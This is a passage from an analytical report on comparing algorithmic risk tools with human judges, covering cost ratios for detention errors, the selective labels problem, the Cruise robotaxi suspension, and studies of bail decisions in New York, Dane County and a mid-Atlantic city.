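False positives also vary in how much harm they do. Three days in jail are less harmful than three months, and a person with a job or small children may lose more than someone without them. In credit, the harm also depends on whose losses are counted, since a refusal loses the lender some profit and may leave the applicant without a home or a business.

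The most serious mistakes are usually the rarest, which makes them hard to compare. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) applies unequal costs to pretrial detention, using published estimates of those costs. In its records of 11,181 defendants, the largest crime category is aggravated assault, with 2,771 cases, and the smallest is murder, with nine. Nine cases are too few to show whether judges or a machine would miss more murders. In the imaginary court, the outcome depends on 40 violent misses among 1,000 defendants, so the court should test the machine on many more cases before relying on the difference.

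### Who sets the cost ratio

According to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), most justice systems have never said which kind of mistake is worse, or by how much. The paper describes two studies of risk tools for young offenders, one from Hennepin County, Minnesota, and one from New York State. The New York study reported the area under the ROC curve but not the false positive or false negative rates, and the Hennepin study did not examine errors.

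If officials do not choose a ratio, the software's default applies. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) notes that the usual programs for logistic regression, a standard method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, give both mistakes equal weight. Its own forecasts of who would miss a court date used a ratio of 2, which it described as illustrative but broadly in line with what the people involved wanted.

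Philadelphia's probation department commissioned a tool that sorts new probationers into low, moderate and high risk. The department gives the smallest caseloads to officers who supervise high-risk probationers. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes a false positive as a lower-risk person under intensive supervision, and a false negative as someone in a lower category who went on to commit a serious crime. Officials decided that a false negative was 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, which makes r about 0.38. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the tool's designers, said that statisticians should not set this ratio, because an agency's leaders have to live with the consequences of its errors.

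Barnes is right that statisticians have no special authority here. But probationers and victims also live with the consequences, and by the institute's account, they had no part in the decision. The officials had also decided, after studying caseloads and staffing, that about 15% of probationers should be in the high-risk group. Because the cost ratio had to produce a group of that size, it may partly reflect how many officers the department has.

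These three ratios (0.1 for murder, 0.38 for serious crime and 2 for a missed court date) differ by up to a factor of 20. They are not inconsistent, because the crimes differ, and so do the consequences for a person wrongly judged to be a risk. A court therefore cannot borrow another agency's ratio without checking which mistakes it covers.

### Evidence on the harm of jail and of crime

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the harms of detention and crime directly. They asked survey respondents to imagine themselves as both the detainee and the victim and to say, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as being burgled. For the median respondent, one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days were as bad as a robbery, and a month was as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers varied little by race, gender or class, or by whether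 respondents had been in jail or been victims of crime.

These answers imply high values of the ratio r. If a false positive means a month in jail and a false negative means an aggravated assault, r is 1. If the false negative is a robbery, r is about 10, assuming the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length. In the imaginary court, if r were 10, releasing everybody would be far better than relying on either the judges or the machine.

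Stevenson and Mayson also count the harm of detaining defendants who would have reoffended, which the cost ratio leaves out. Jail is just as unpleasant for these defendants, and the law presumes them innocent too. They argue that the ban on punishing people before trial forbids courts from discounting this harm. If every detention does harm r, including the true positives, detaining a defendant is worthwhile only when p is greater than r, instead of r / (1 + r). The cutoff rises from 33% to 50% when r is 0.5, and from 50% to 100% when r is 1.

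In the example, the judges detain 430 people and the machine detains 540. If every detention costs r, whether or not it is correct, the break-even cost ratio falls from 1.2 to about 0.55. At r = 0.5, the machine's advantage shrinks from 35 to 5. A court should therefore decide whether a correct detention has a cost before it decides how bad an incorrect one is.

Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent crime is almost never justified. They cite a study of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. The survey is limited because respondents only imagined a month in jail, and the questions left out the fear that crime causes in a neighbourhood and the loss that a prisoner's family suffers. Stevenson and Mayson reasonably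 expect both crime and detention to cause such indirect harms, but that does not show that the harms cancel out.

Other surveys suggest a lower ratio. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, asked more than 12,000 Americans whether convicting an innocent person or failing to convict a guilty one harms society more. Of these, 61% thought the two mistakes equally bad, 25% thought convicting the innocent was worse, and 14% thought failing to convict the guilty was worse. These views are far from the principle of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They also differ from the results of the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, in which 74% said that convicting the innocent was worse. That survey offered only two answers, so people who thought the mistakes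 equally bad had to pick one or decline to answer.

Garrett and Mitchell asked about convictions, and about harm to society rather than to oneself, so their results do not contradict Stevenson and Mayson's. A court could reasonably cite either survey, and the two would give it very different ratios. People also act on these attitudes. In one experiment that Garrett and Mitchell describe, mock jurors who most wanted to avoid acquitting the guilty convicted 58% of the time, compared with 25% for those who most wanted to avoid convicting the innocent, on the same evidence. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* summarises more recent work from the same group, which found that having a defence lawyer quote Blackstone's principle did not change this. Judges in a human-only baseline may differ from one another in the same way.

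### When people disagree about the costs

The break-even ratio shows whether a disagreement about r affects the choice between the machine and the judges. With the machine at its original cutoff, a prosecutor who thinks r is 0.2 and a defence lawyer who thinks it is 1 should both prefer the machine, because both ratios are below 1.2, so they don't need to settle their argument about values. If the defence lawyer thinks r is 3, the argument has to be settled, and more data on accuracy will not settle it. Somebody with the authority to make public policy, such as a legislature, then has to choose a ratio and give reasons for it. Until that happens, a claim that the machine "matches or beats" people is true only for those who weigh the two kinds of mistake in a particular way.

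Some people reject using a ratio at all. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a work of philosophy, argues that needless detention harms people and arguably also violates their rights, and leaves open how a court should weigh rights against welfare. It adds that detaining people who would have reoffended may also violate their rights. A court that takes this view could fix the number of false positives instead of weighing them against missed reoffenders. For example, it could set the machine's cutoff so that it detains 150 harmless defendants, as the judges do, and then count the reoffenders it misses. If the machine missed 122 and the judges missed 120, the machine would narrowly fail the test. The test needs no ratio, but it treats the judges' 150 needless detentions as acceptable, which a defender of rights might well dispute.

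### Errors that a person would not have made

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people will still make some that they would have avoided. Lehner and Yeo built their analysis of cancer scans around these cases. Their counterfactual outcomes matrix sorts patients by whether they have cancer, what the clinician concludes with the AI tool, and what the same clinician would have concluded without it. These are their illustrative numbers for 1,000 patients:

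| | Cancer diagnosed either way | Diagnosed only with the tool | Diagnosed only without the tool | Not diagnosed either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| Does not have cancer | 90 | 70 | 90 | 550 |

The middle columns show the cases where the tool changes the decision. An ordinary table of errors would combine the 10 cancers missed because of the tool with the 30 that the clinician would have missed anyway.

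Lehner and Yeo value a cancer found at 2, a cancer missed at −10, a false alarm at −1 and a correct all-clear at 1, which gives an average per patient of 0.18 without the tool and 0.400 with it. They then add a second set of values for decisions that the tool changed, each multiplied by the chance that somebody finds out. A cancer missed because of the tool subtracts another 30 for the clinic, with an 80% chance of discovery, while a cancer found because of the tool adds 5, with only a 1% chance. Together with smaller amounts for false alarms, these adjustments total −0.248, which reduces the value of using the tool from 0.400 to 0.152.

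Lehner and Yeo acknowledge that they made these numbers up, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the penalty were 26 instead of 30, or the chance of discovery 70% instead of 80%, the clinic would be slightly better off with the tool. The example does not show how often blame outweighs a benefit to patients.

The same reasoning applies to parole. Suppose a more accurate algorithm replaces COMPAS. If it recommends releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, a journalist can run the old program and find that COMPAS would have kept that person in prison. If the new algorithm keeps a dangerous person in prison whom COMPAS would have released, no crime occurs, so nobody checks what COMPAS would have recommended. People therefore see only the differences where the new algorithm failed. Lehner and Yeo suggest showing judges and parole boards both algorithms' recommendations for a time,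 so that people can also trace crimes to COMPAS's advice.

However, avoiding blame reduces the benefit to patients. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the AI decides the cases in which it is confident and people decide the rest. Where the AI and the clinicians disagree most often, this improves patients' outcomes by 0.078 compared with clinicians alone. If the AI is never allowed to clear a patient by itself, the penalty for blame almost disappears, but the improvement falls to 0.066. Neither figure includes the cost of the additional human review.

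### The Cruise suspension

Lehner and Yeo's real case, the suspension of Cruise's robotaxis, looks more complicated in the official documents. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over at up to 7 miles per hour with the pedestrian still underneath.

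The department issued the order on the grounds that the cars were unsafe, because this manoeuvre suggested they might not respond properly when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. At a meeting the day after the accident, officials saw a video that ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. They learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. According to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*, Cruise replied that it had shared the material proactively and swiftly.

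Lehner and Yeo do not mention the second ground, which would have justified suspending a company whatever its safety record. The first ground concerns future risk as well as blame, because a car that drags somebody because it does not recognise that a person is underneath may do it again, and so may every other car with the same software. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver, which is consistent with concern about what the cars would do unsupervised. The case is therefore weak evidence that regulators ignore average safety when a machine makes an unusual mistake.

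### Whether blame should count

An organisation may have good reason to fear blame, but a public decision should not necessarily take that into account. The victim of a crime suffers equally whether a judge or a machine released the offender. Suppose 20 of the machine's 60 false negatives in the imaginary court are people the judges would have detained. The machine then also catches 80 people the judges would have released. With r at 0.5, an extra penalty of only 1.75 for each of those 20 would be enough to reverse the result in favour of the judges, which would mean 60 more victims.

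To test the penalties, suppose that Lehner and Yeo's clinic already used the tool and somebody proposed going back to clinicians alone. They would miss 25 cancers that the existing practice would have caught. With the same penalties and chances of discovery, the value of the change would be about −0.43, compared with 0.400 for keeping the tool. The penalties thus favour whatever the clinic is already doing, which makes them a poor measure of harm to patients.

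There are better reasons to look closely at errors that people would have avoided. They can reveal a fault that will recur, as the Cruise accident may have done, and the estimate of future errors should include such faults. Public anger could also end a useful programme early, and the forecast of its benefits should be lower to reflect that risk. Both reasons concern real outcomes, so an organisation can include them without treating blame as a harm in itself.

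The public may not want a stricter standard for machines, either. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson had about 9,000 Americans choose between pairs of decision-makers for bail and for bank loans. Each decision-maker was described as a person or an algorithm, with varying rates of crime or default and varying false positive rates for white and minority people. When performance was equal, respondents on average preferred people, largely because many believed that people do better in the real world. But they weighed crime, default and false positives in much the same way for people as for algorithms. The experiment measured choices between statistics, and opinions may change after a shocking case.

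### Losses that depend on what would have happened

Lehner and Yeo compare a decision with the one a person would have made. Other research compares the outcome of a decision with the outcome the opposite decision would have produced. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study losses that depend on both outcomes. The loss from a false positive is one example, because a detention is needless only if the defendant would have done no harm when free.

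A court may be able to compare two policies even though nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under both decisions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 defendants are harmless. The number of them in jail is 600 minus the number released, so if judges release 450 harmless people and a machine releases 400, the machine produces 50 more false positives. The court can calculate this without knowing which prisoners were harmless. Koch and Imai generalize this result by proving that, when a court has only two options, any loss that adds up a separate term for each possible outcome ranks policies in the same way as some loss based only on what actually happened. The data can then identify the better policy if the recorded facts account for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

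The equivalence no longer holds when there are more options. If a judge can release a defendant, order electronic monitoring or impose detention, a loss can include a penalty for every milder option that would also have prevented a crime. Koch and Imai show that the best policy under such a loss may not be the best under any ordinary loss. Other losses cannot be calculated from the data, such as one with a special penalty for releasing somebody who would have committed a crime when free but not when monitored. To apply it, a court would need to know how often both are true of the same person.

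Critics have also questioned whether preferences of this kind make sense. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection based on Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose we give full credit when the first gun spares somebody whom the second would have killed, but only half credit in the opposite case. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected credit is 5/42 for the first gun and 3/42 for the second, so the rule favors the deadlier gun.

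Koch and colleagues then apply the same numbers to bail. One in six defendants is rearrested after simple release and one in seven after cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents an arrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably prefer release, although it leads to more arrests overall. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they apply to both possible outcomes together. The judge is therefore consistent, but so is the roulette player, so the proof does not establish that the judge is right. No court can check the independence assumption either, because no defendant is both released and given cash bail at the same hearing.

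## Running the comparison in bail and recidivism decisions

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released, so court records show outcomes only for the people judges released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the selective labels problem (a "label" in machine learning is a recorded outcome), using a term from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and others.

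Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and jail the rest, and 105 of those released reoffend. The judges have made 105 false negatives, but their false positives could number anywhere from 0 to 300, because we can't know how many of the 300 jailed defendants would have reoffended if released. A machine's error count is even less certain. Suppose it would also release 700 defendants, including 600 whom the judges released, and 60 of those 600 reoffended. The judges jailed the other 100, so the machine's false negatives could number anywhere from 60 to 160. The judges instead released 100 defendants whom the machine would have jailed, and 45 of them reoffended. The machine therefore does better than the judges only if fewer than 45 of the 100 jailed defendants on its release list would have reoffended.

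An analyst could use the reoffending rate among similar people who were released, say 10%, as an estimate for the 100, but this goes wrong when judges have private information, meaning facts about a case that the machine's data do not contain. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), and their earlier working paper gives the example of gang tattoos. Suppose judges know that a certain tattoo is a sign of high risk and never release a young person who has one. An analyst whose records do not mention tattoos would assume that the young people in jail are as safe as those released, none of whom has the tattoo, and would overrate a machine that released the jailed group.

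Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the choice mathematically. An analyst who allows for private information can generally calculate only a range for the machine's performance. A single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's decision is unrelated to how those people would behave if released. Missing outcomes also affect how developers build the machine. A detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date. As *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out, the record therefore reflects the decision to detain and not how likely the person was to appear.

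Experiments with online participants, such as those by Lin and colleagues, avoid the problem by using cases whose outcomes are already known. A court that wants to compare its own judges with a machine cannot limit itself to such cases, but three groups of researchers have found ways to make the comparison.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more people than others. New York law required judges at bail hearings to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted missed court dates. The researchers call these "crime" for short, which can make their headline results sound as if they are about crime in the ordinary sense. Their 2017 working paper describes 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

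The predicted risk of missing court averaged 62.6% for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have knowingly accepted it because they thought jail was very harmful. To distinguish between these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so judges in the same courthouse saw similar defendants.

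"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" sorts judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges ranked defendants by risk as the machine does, the second group would have jailed the riskiest of the people the first group released. All the additional detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them did. The rest came from people with lower predicted risks.

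This comparison largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it only adds detentions. The analyst starts with the people released by the most lenient judges, whose behaviour after release is known, and removes those with the highest predicted risk until as many people are detained as under a stricter group of judges. The second most lenient group had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient. Selecting the same number of additional detainees by predicted risk would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. Matching the judges' 9.9% reduction this way would have raised the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6.

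The method would overstate the machine's performance if the most lenient judges were unusually good at using unrecorded information, because the machine starts from their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict the behaviour of people released by the others. If the lenient judges had been keeping bad risks in jail because of unrecorded information, the model would have predicted too few missed court dates, but its predictions were about right.

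### The simulated gains

Handing every decision to the machine would also mean releasing people whom the judges jailed. To simulate this, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released. The machine reduces missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jails up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Per 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed about 264 people, and about 113 others missed court. The machine could reduce the number who missed court to about 85, or the number jailed to about 154.

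The comparison is much easier to interpret when the judges and the machine jail the same number of people. If the jail holds 264 people either way, each additional person the machine correctly detains takes the place of somebody who would have returned to court. False negatives and false positives then fall by the same number, so the machine is better however the two kinds of mistake are weighed against each other, provided that all mistakes of the same kind are equally bad.

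The filled-in outcomes could still be too favourable. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested an extreme assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court. The machine still reduced missed court dates by about 14% (58% of the original reduction) and jailing by about 19% (44% of the original reduction). The reductions stayed this large because most of the machine's advantage comes from detaining high-risk people whom the judges released, and their outcomes are known. Private information alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

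They also tested whether judges benefited from information that only they had. They trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, then simulated releasing defendants in order of that probability, highest first. The model used only the recorded facts, yet it did better than the real judges by a wide margin. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual practice, such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse on average.

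The machine's advantage was smaller in a national dataset of about 151,000 people arrested for felonies in 40 large urban counties. A bad outcome in this dataset was a missed court date or a new arrest. The machine reduced bad outcomes by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5% at the same rate of bad outcomes.

### What else judges may want

The main objection to these results is that judges may care about outcomes other than the one the machine predicts, such as violence. Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting error "omitted payoff bias".

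In New York, the machine also did better than the judges on violent crime. Jailing as many people as the judges did, but choosing them only by the machine's ranking of their risk of missing court, reduced arrests for new crimes by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A machine trained to predict those three crimes reduced them by 57.3% and still did better than the judges on missed court dates. The researchers report that the gains do not require wider racial disparities.

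These checks work well for aims that the records measure, but less well for others, such as sparing a single parent from jail. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because New York law did not allow judges to pursue such aims at bail hearings. They warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as reoffending. A machine that predicts reoffending better than a judge could therefore still produce worse sentences.

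The New York study also falls short of testing the human-only bar, because a local non-profit gave the judges a recommendation for each defendant, based on a six-item checklist that included whether the person had a phone and a local address. The baseline is therefore the performance of judges with simple advice. The study compares this with a machine that decides cases alone, though no court has ever let it decide one. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such a tool to aid judges, who might not follow it.

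### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested the Public Safety Assessment. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the trial, says scientists funded by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the tool from past data. The tool uses nine factors drawn from a person's age and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag if the risk of a violent crime is high. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets people go without paying a deposit.

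Court commissioners, whom the study calls judges, make these decisions. They do not have to follow the tool, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. During the trial, they received the tool's report in a randomly chosen half of cases and decided the other half without it. A false positive here is a person given cash bail who would have committed no new crime if released on a signature bond. This is a milder mistake than the needless detentions in earlier examples, since some people pay the bail and go free.

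The trial did not remove the selective labels problem. Nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can count the false positives in either half. But it is possible to calculate the difference between the halves:

1. In each half, count the people released on signature bonds who committed a new crime. These are the false negatives, and all of them are in the records.
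2. Because chance decided which cases came with a report, both halves should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows what that share is.
3. Each additional harmless person released on a signature bond therefore means one fewer false positive. If the judge releases 570 such people per 1,000 cases when deciding alone and 580 with advice, advice prevents 10 false positives, and the unknown share does not matter.

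This reasoning holds however much private information judges have, but it requires that the report affect defendants only through the judge's decision. That could fail if a judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour. It also requires that advice in one case not influence the judge's decision in another. To make this second assumption more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, which left 1,891 cases. The rate of new criminal activity was 25%.

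The tool's advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The overall error rate was unchanged, and neither false negatives nor false positives changed significantly. The judge did pay some attention to the report, because disagreement with the tool's recommendation fell by about 5.6 percentage points, from slightly over 30% of cases when the judge decided alone.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the tool might help. The best rule they found would show the report only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was raised. It would reduce the error rate by 0.01, or one mistake per 100 cases. They then looked for a rule under which the judge would follow the tool in some cases. The best such rule reduced the error rate by 0.004, or four mistakes per 1,000 cases, under the least favourable assumption about the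 missing outcomes.

These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of their method. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found that the tool changed little. Decisions moved modestly towards its recommendations, but new crime, missed court dates and days in jail did not change. *Man and machine* likewise concludes from the wider literature that such tools have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dane County had already decided to keep using the tool. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that judges would receive the tool's report in every eligible case from January 2020, four years before the trial's final report.

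### What the trial shows about the tool alone

The tool never decided a case by itself, so the trial has no group in which to count its mistakes. But its recommendation is known for every defendant, including those whose judge did not see it. An earlier version of the study, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), gives the numbers for the 943 cases that the judge decided alone:

| | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
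|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge gives cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the tool agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the 195 and the 89 defendants on whom they disagree matter. The judge released the 195 on signature bonds, so their behaviour is known, but we don't know how the 89 who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The trial can therefore only put limits on the difference between the tool and the judge.

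A rough calculation shows how the limits work. Suppose the 195 committed new crimes at the trial's overall rate of 25%. By giving them all cash bail, the tool would avoid 49 of the judge's false negatives and add 146 false positives. What happens next depends on the 89:

- If none of the 89 would commit a new crime, the tool corrects 89 of the judge's false positives. Overall it makes 57 more false positives than the judge and 49 fewer false negatives.
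- If all of them would, the tool adds 89 false negatives. Overall it makes 146 more false positives than the judge and 40 more false negatives.

The tool makes more false positives than the judge in either case, but it could make more or fewer false negatives. If it makes fewer, the judge is the better choice at cost ratios above about 0.86 (49 divided by 57), and if it makes more, the judge is better at every cost ratio. The judge is therefore better above 0.86 whatever the 89 would have done, while below 0.86 the answer depends on what they would have done. We cannot conclude at any cost ratio that the tool is better, because we cannot rule out that it makes more false negatives.

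Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern with a more careful method that combines both halves of the trial to narrow the limits. The tool alone produced significantly more false positives than the judge alone, but the two did not clearly differ in false negatives. The judge was preferable at cost ratios of 1.78 and above. Below 1.78, the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was not shown to be preferable at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

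The 1.78 figure is higher than 0.86 partly because it allows for chance variation. It is the cost ratio at which the evidence for the judge becomes statistically significant, which is not quite the same as the break-even ratio. A court that used a ratio of 0.38, as Philadelphia's probation department did for a different decision, could not tell from this trial which option was better. The tool fails at every ratio if the human-only bar requires evidence that the tool is better, whereas evidence that the judge is better exists only at ratios of 1.78 and above.

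Researchers can use the same method, without running a new trial, to test any program that makes a recommendation from the recorded facts. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, on the same inputs as the Public Safety Assessment. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and produced many more false positives. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so this result is mainly of historical interest. Researchers could run a current model on the same cases, but it would still have only those few facts about each person.

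### Judges who override the algorithm

Judges in many courts already see a tool's recommendation, and the practical question is whether they should be free to override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's risk tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

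A judge might override the tool to release more or fewer people than its designers wanted, or because the judge disagrees with its ranking of who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests the judge's skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they move the tool's cutoff so that it would also release 80%, then compare how many of the released people miss court or are arrested again. A judge who used the tool's ranking with a different cutoff would get the same result as the tool, so any difference must come from overrides that change the ranking.

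The judge's side of this comparison is in the records. The tool's side is not, because the tool would release some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Take all defendants whose risk scores fall below a given cutoff. Cases reach judges almost at random within a shift, so each judge sees a similar group of these people.
2. For each judge, plot the share of this group that the judge released against the share of those released who went on to miss court or be arrested. Some judges released nearly everybody, so their results are close to what the whole group would do.
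3. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The height of the line there is the estimated rate of misconduct if everybody below the cutoff went free.

The tool recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and the estimate for that group is 13.8%. A judge with the same release rate has to do better than 13.8% to beat the tool.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for chance variation, 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and the other 10% do better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

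An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Random release would give about the same 14.7%, so a judge with a higher rate is choosing worse than chance. The 69% estimate is uncertain, and the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%. The 90% figure is more precise.

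Both figures depend on extending the line. Without that extension, an analyst who knew nothing about the detained defendants could say only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The result is fairly robust because some judges released almost all the low-risk defendants, so the line does not have to go far beyond the data.

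Judges' other aims could also affect the comparison, even though the law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The share was at least 74% in every subgroup they examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. Judges may still respond to pressures that these checks miss. A separate study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges followed recommendations to detain more often just before they faced re-election. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) suggests that a recommendation to release can also protect a judge from blame.

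### How the better judges differ

The 10% are unlikely to have just been lucky. Judges who did well against the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for chance variation. Angelova and colleagues then compared a higher-skill group of judges with a lower-skill group. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and treated the facts available to it similarly.

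The difference seems to lie in private information. As Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York, the researchers built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The higher-skill judges did better than their model, so whatever else they considered improved their decisions, while the lower-skill judges did worse than theirs. The New York finding that private information made decisions worse may therefore apply to the average judge but not to all judges.

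The judges' risk reports contained details that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and signs of mental illness. Lower-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. In a survey, lower-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while higher-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail. Lower-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The higher-skill judges' release rate did not change significantly.

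The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which is fair because it comes from 62 judges in one city. A court would also struggle to act on it. Experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were less likely to be in the higher-skill group, but that is a poor basis for deciding who may override the tool. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

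### Why the studies point in different directions

In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, a machine appears to do better than most judges. In Dane County, it appears to do worse than the judge, at least when false positives are weighted heavily. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | New York City | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Machine-learning model built by the researchers | Public Safety Assessment | City's own scoring system |
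| Bad outcome | Missed court date | New crime | Either |
| Advice the judges had | Six-item checklist | None in half of cases, the tool's report in the rest | The tool's report |
| Tool's cutoff | Set to match the judges' detention rate | The tool's own recommendation | Set to match each judge's release rate |

The cutoff may matter most. In the cases that the Dane County judge decided alone, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge required it for 25%. A tool this much stricter will usually make more false positives, even if it ranks people by risk just as well as the judge does. The other two studies rule out this effect by making the machine exactly as strict as the judges. Dane County's comparison shows what would happen if the court adopted the tool's recommendations unchanged, which is useful for the court to know, but it does not show that the judge is better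 at telling who will commit a crime. The difference in cutoffs also explains why the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives matters in Dane County but not in the other two studies, where the machine and the judges detain equal numbers.

Sophisticated software probably explains less of the algorithm's advantage over judges. Angelova and colleagues tested a machine-learning model of the kind used in New York on their own data. It reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points more than the simple scoring system used in the city they studied, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. However, the city had developed and tested its scoring system on its own defendants, and a tool built on data from elsewhere might perform less well.

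The courts also gave judges different opportunities to learn about defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before a video hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. These judges had little chance to gain useful private information. Judges who question defendants or hear from their lawyers might add more, so the 90% figure may not apply to them.

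The study compares full automation with judges who had the tool's advice, so that figure also doesn't mean that 90% of judges would do worse than the algorithm if they worked alone. Cases where the advice changed a judge's mind count as agreement, and overrides are only the disagreements that remain. Of the three studies, only the Dane County trial measured judges who had no tool at all, as a human-only baseline requires. Even there, Ben-Michael and colleagues' separate analysis of overrides found no sign that the judge reliably chose the right recommendations to reject.

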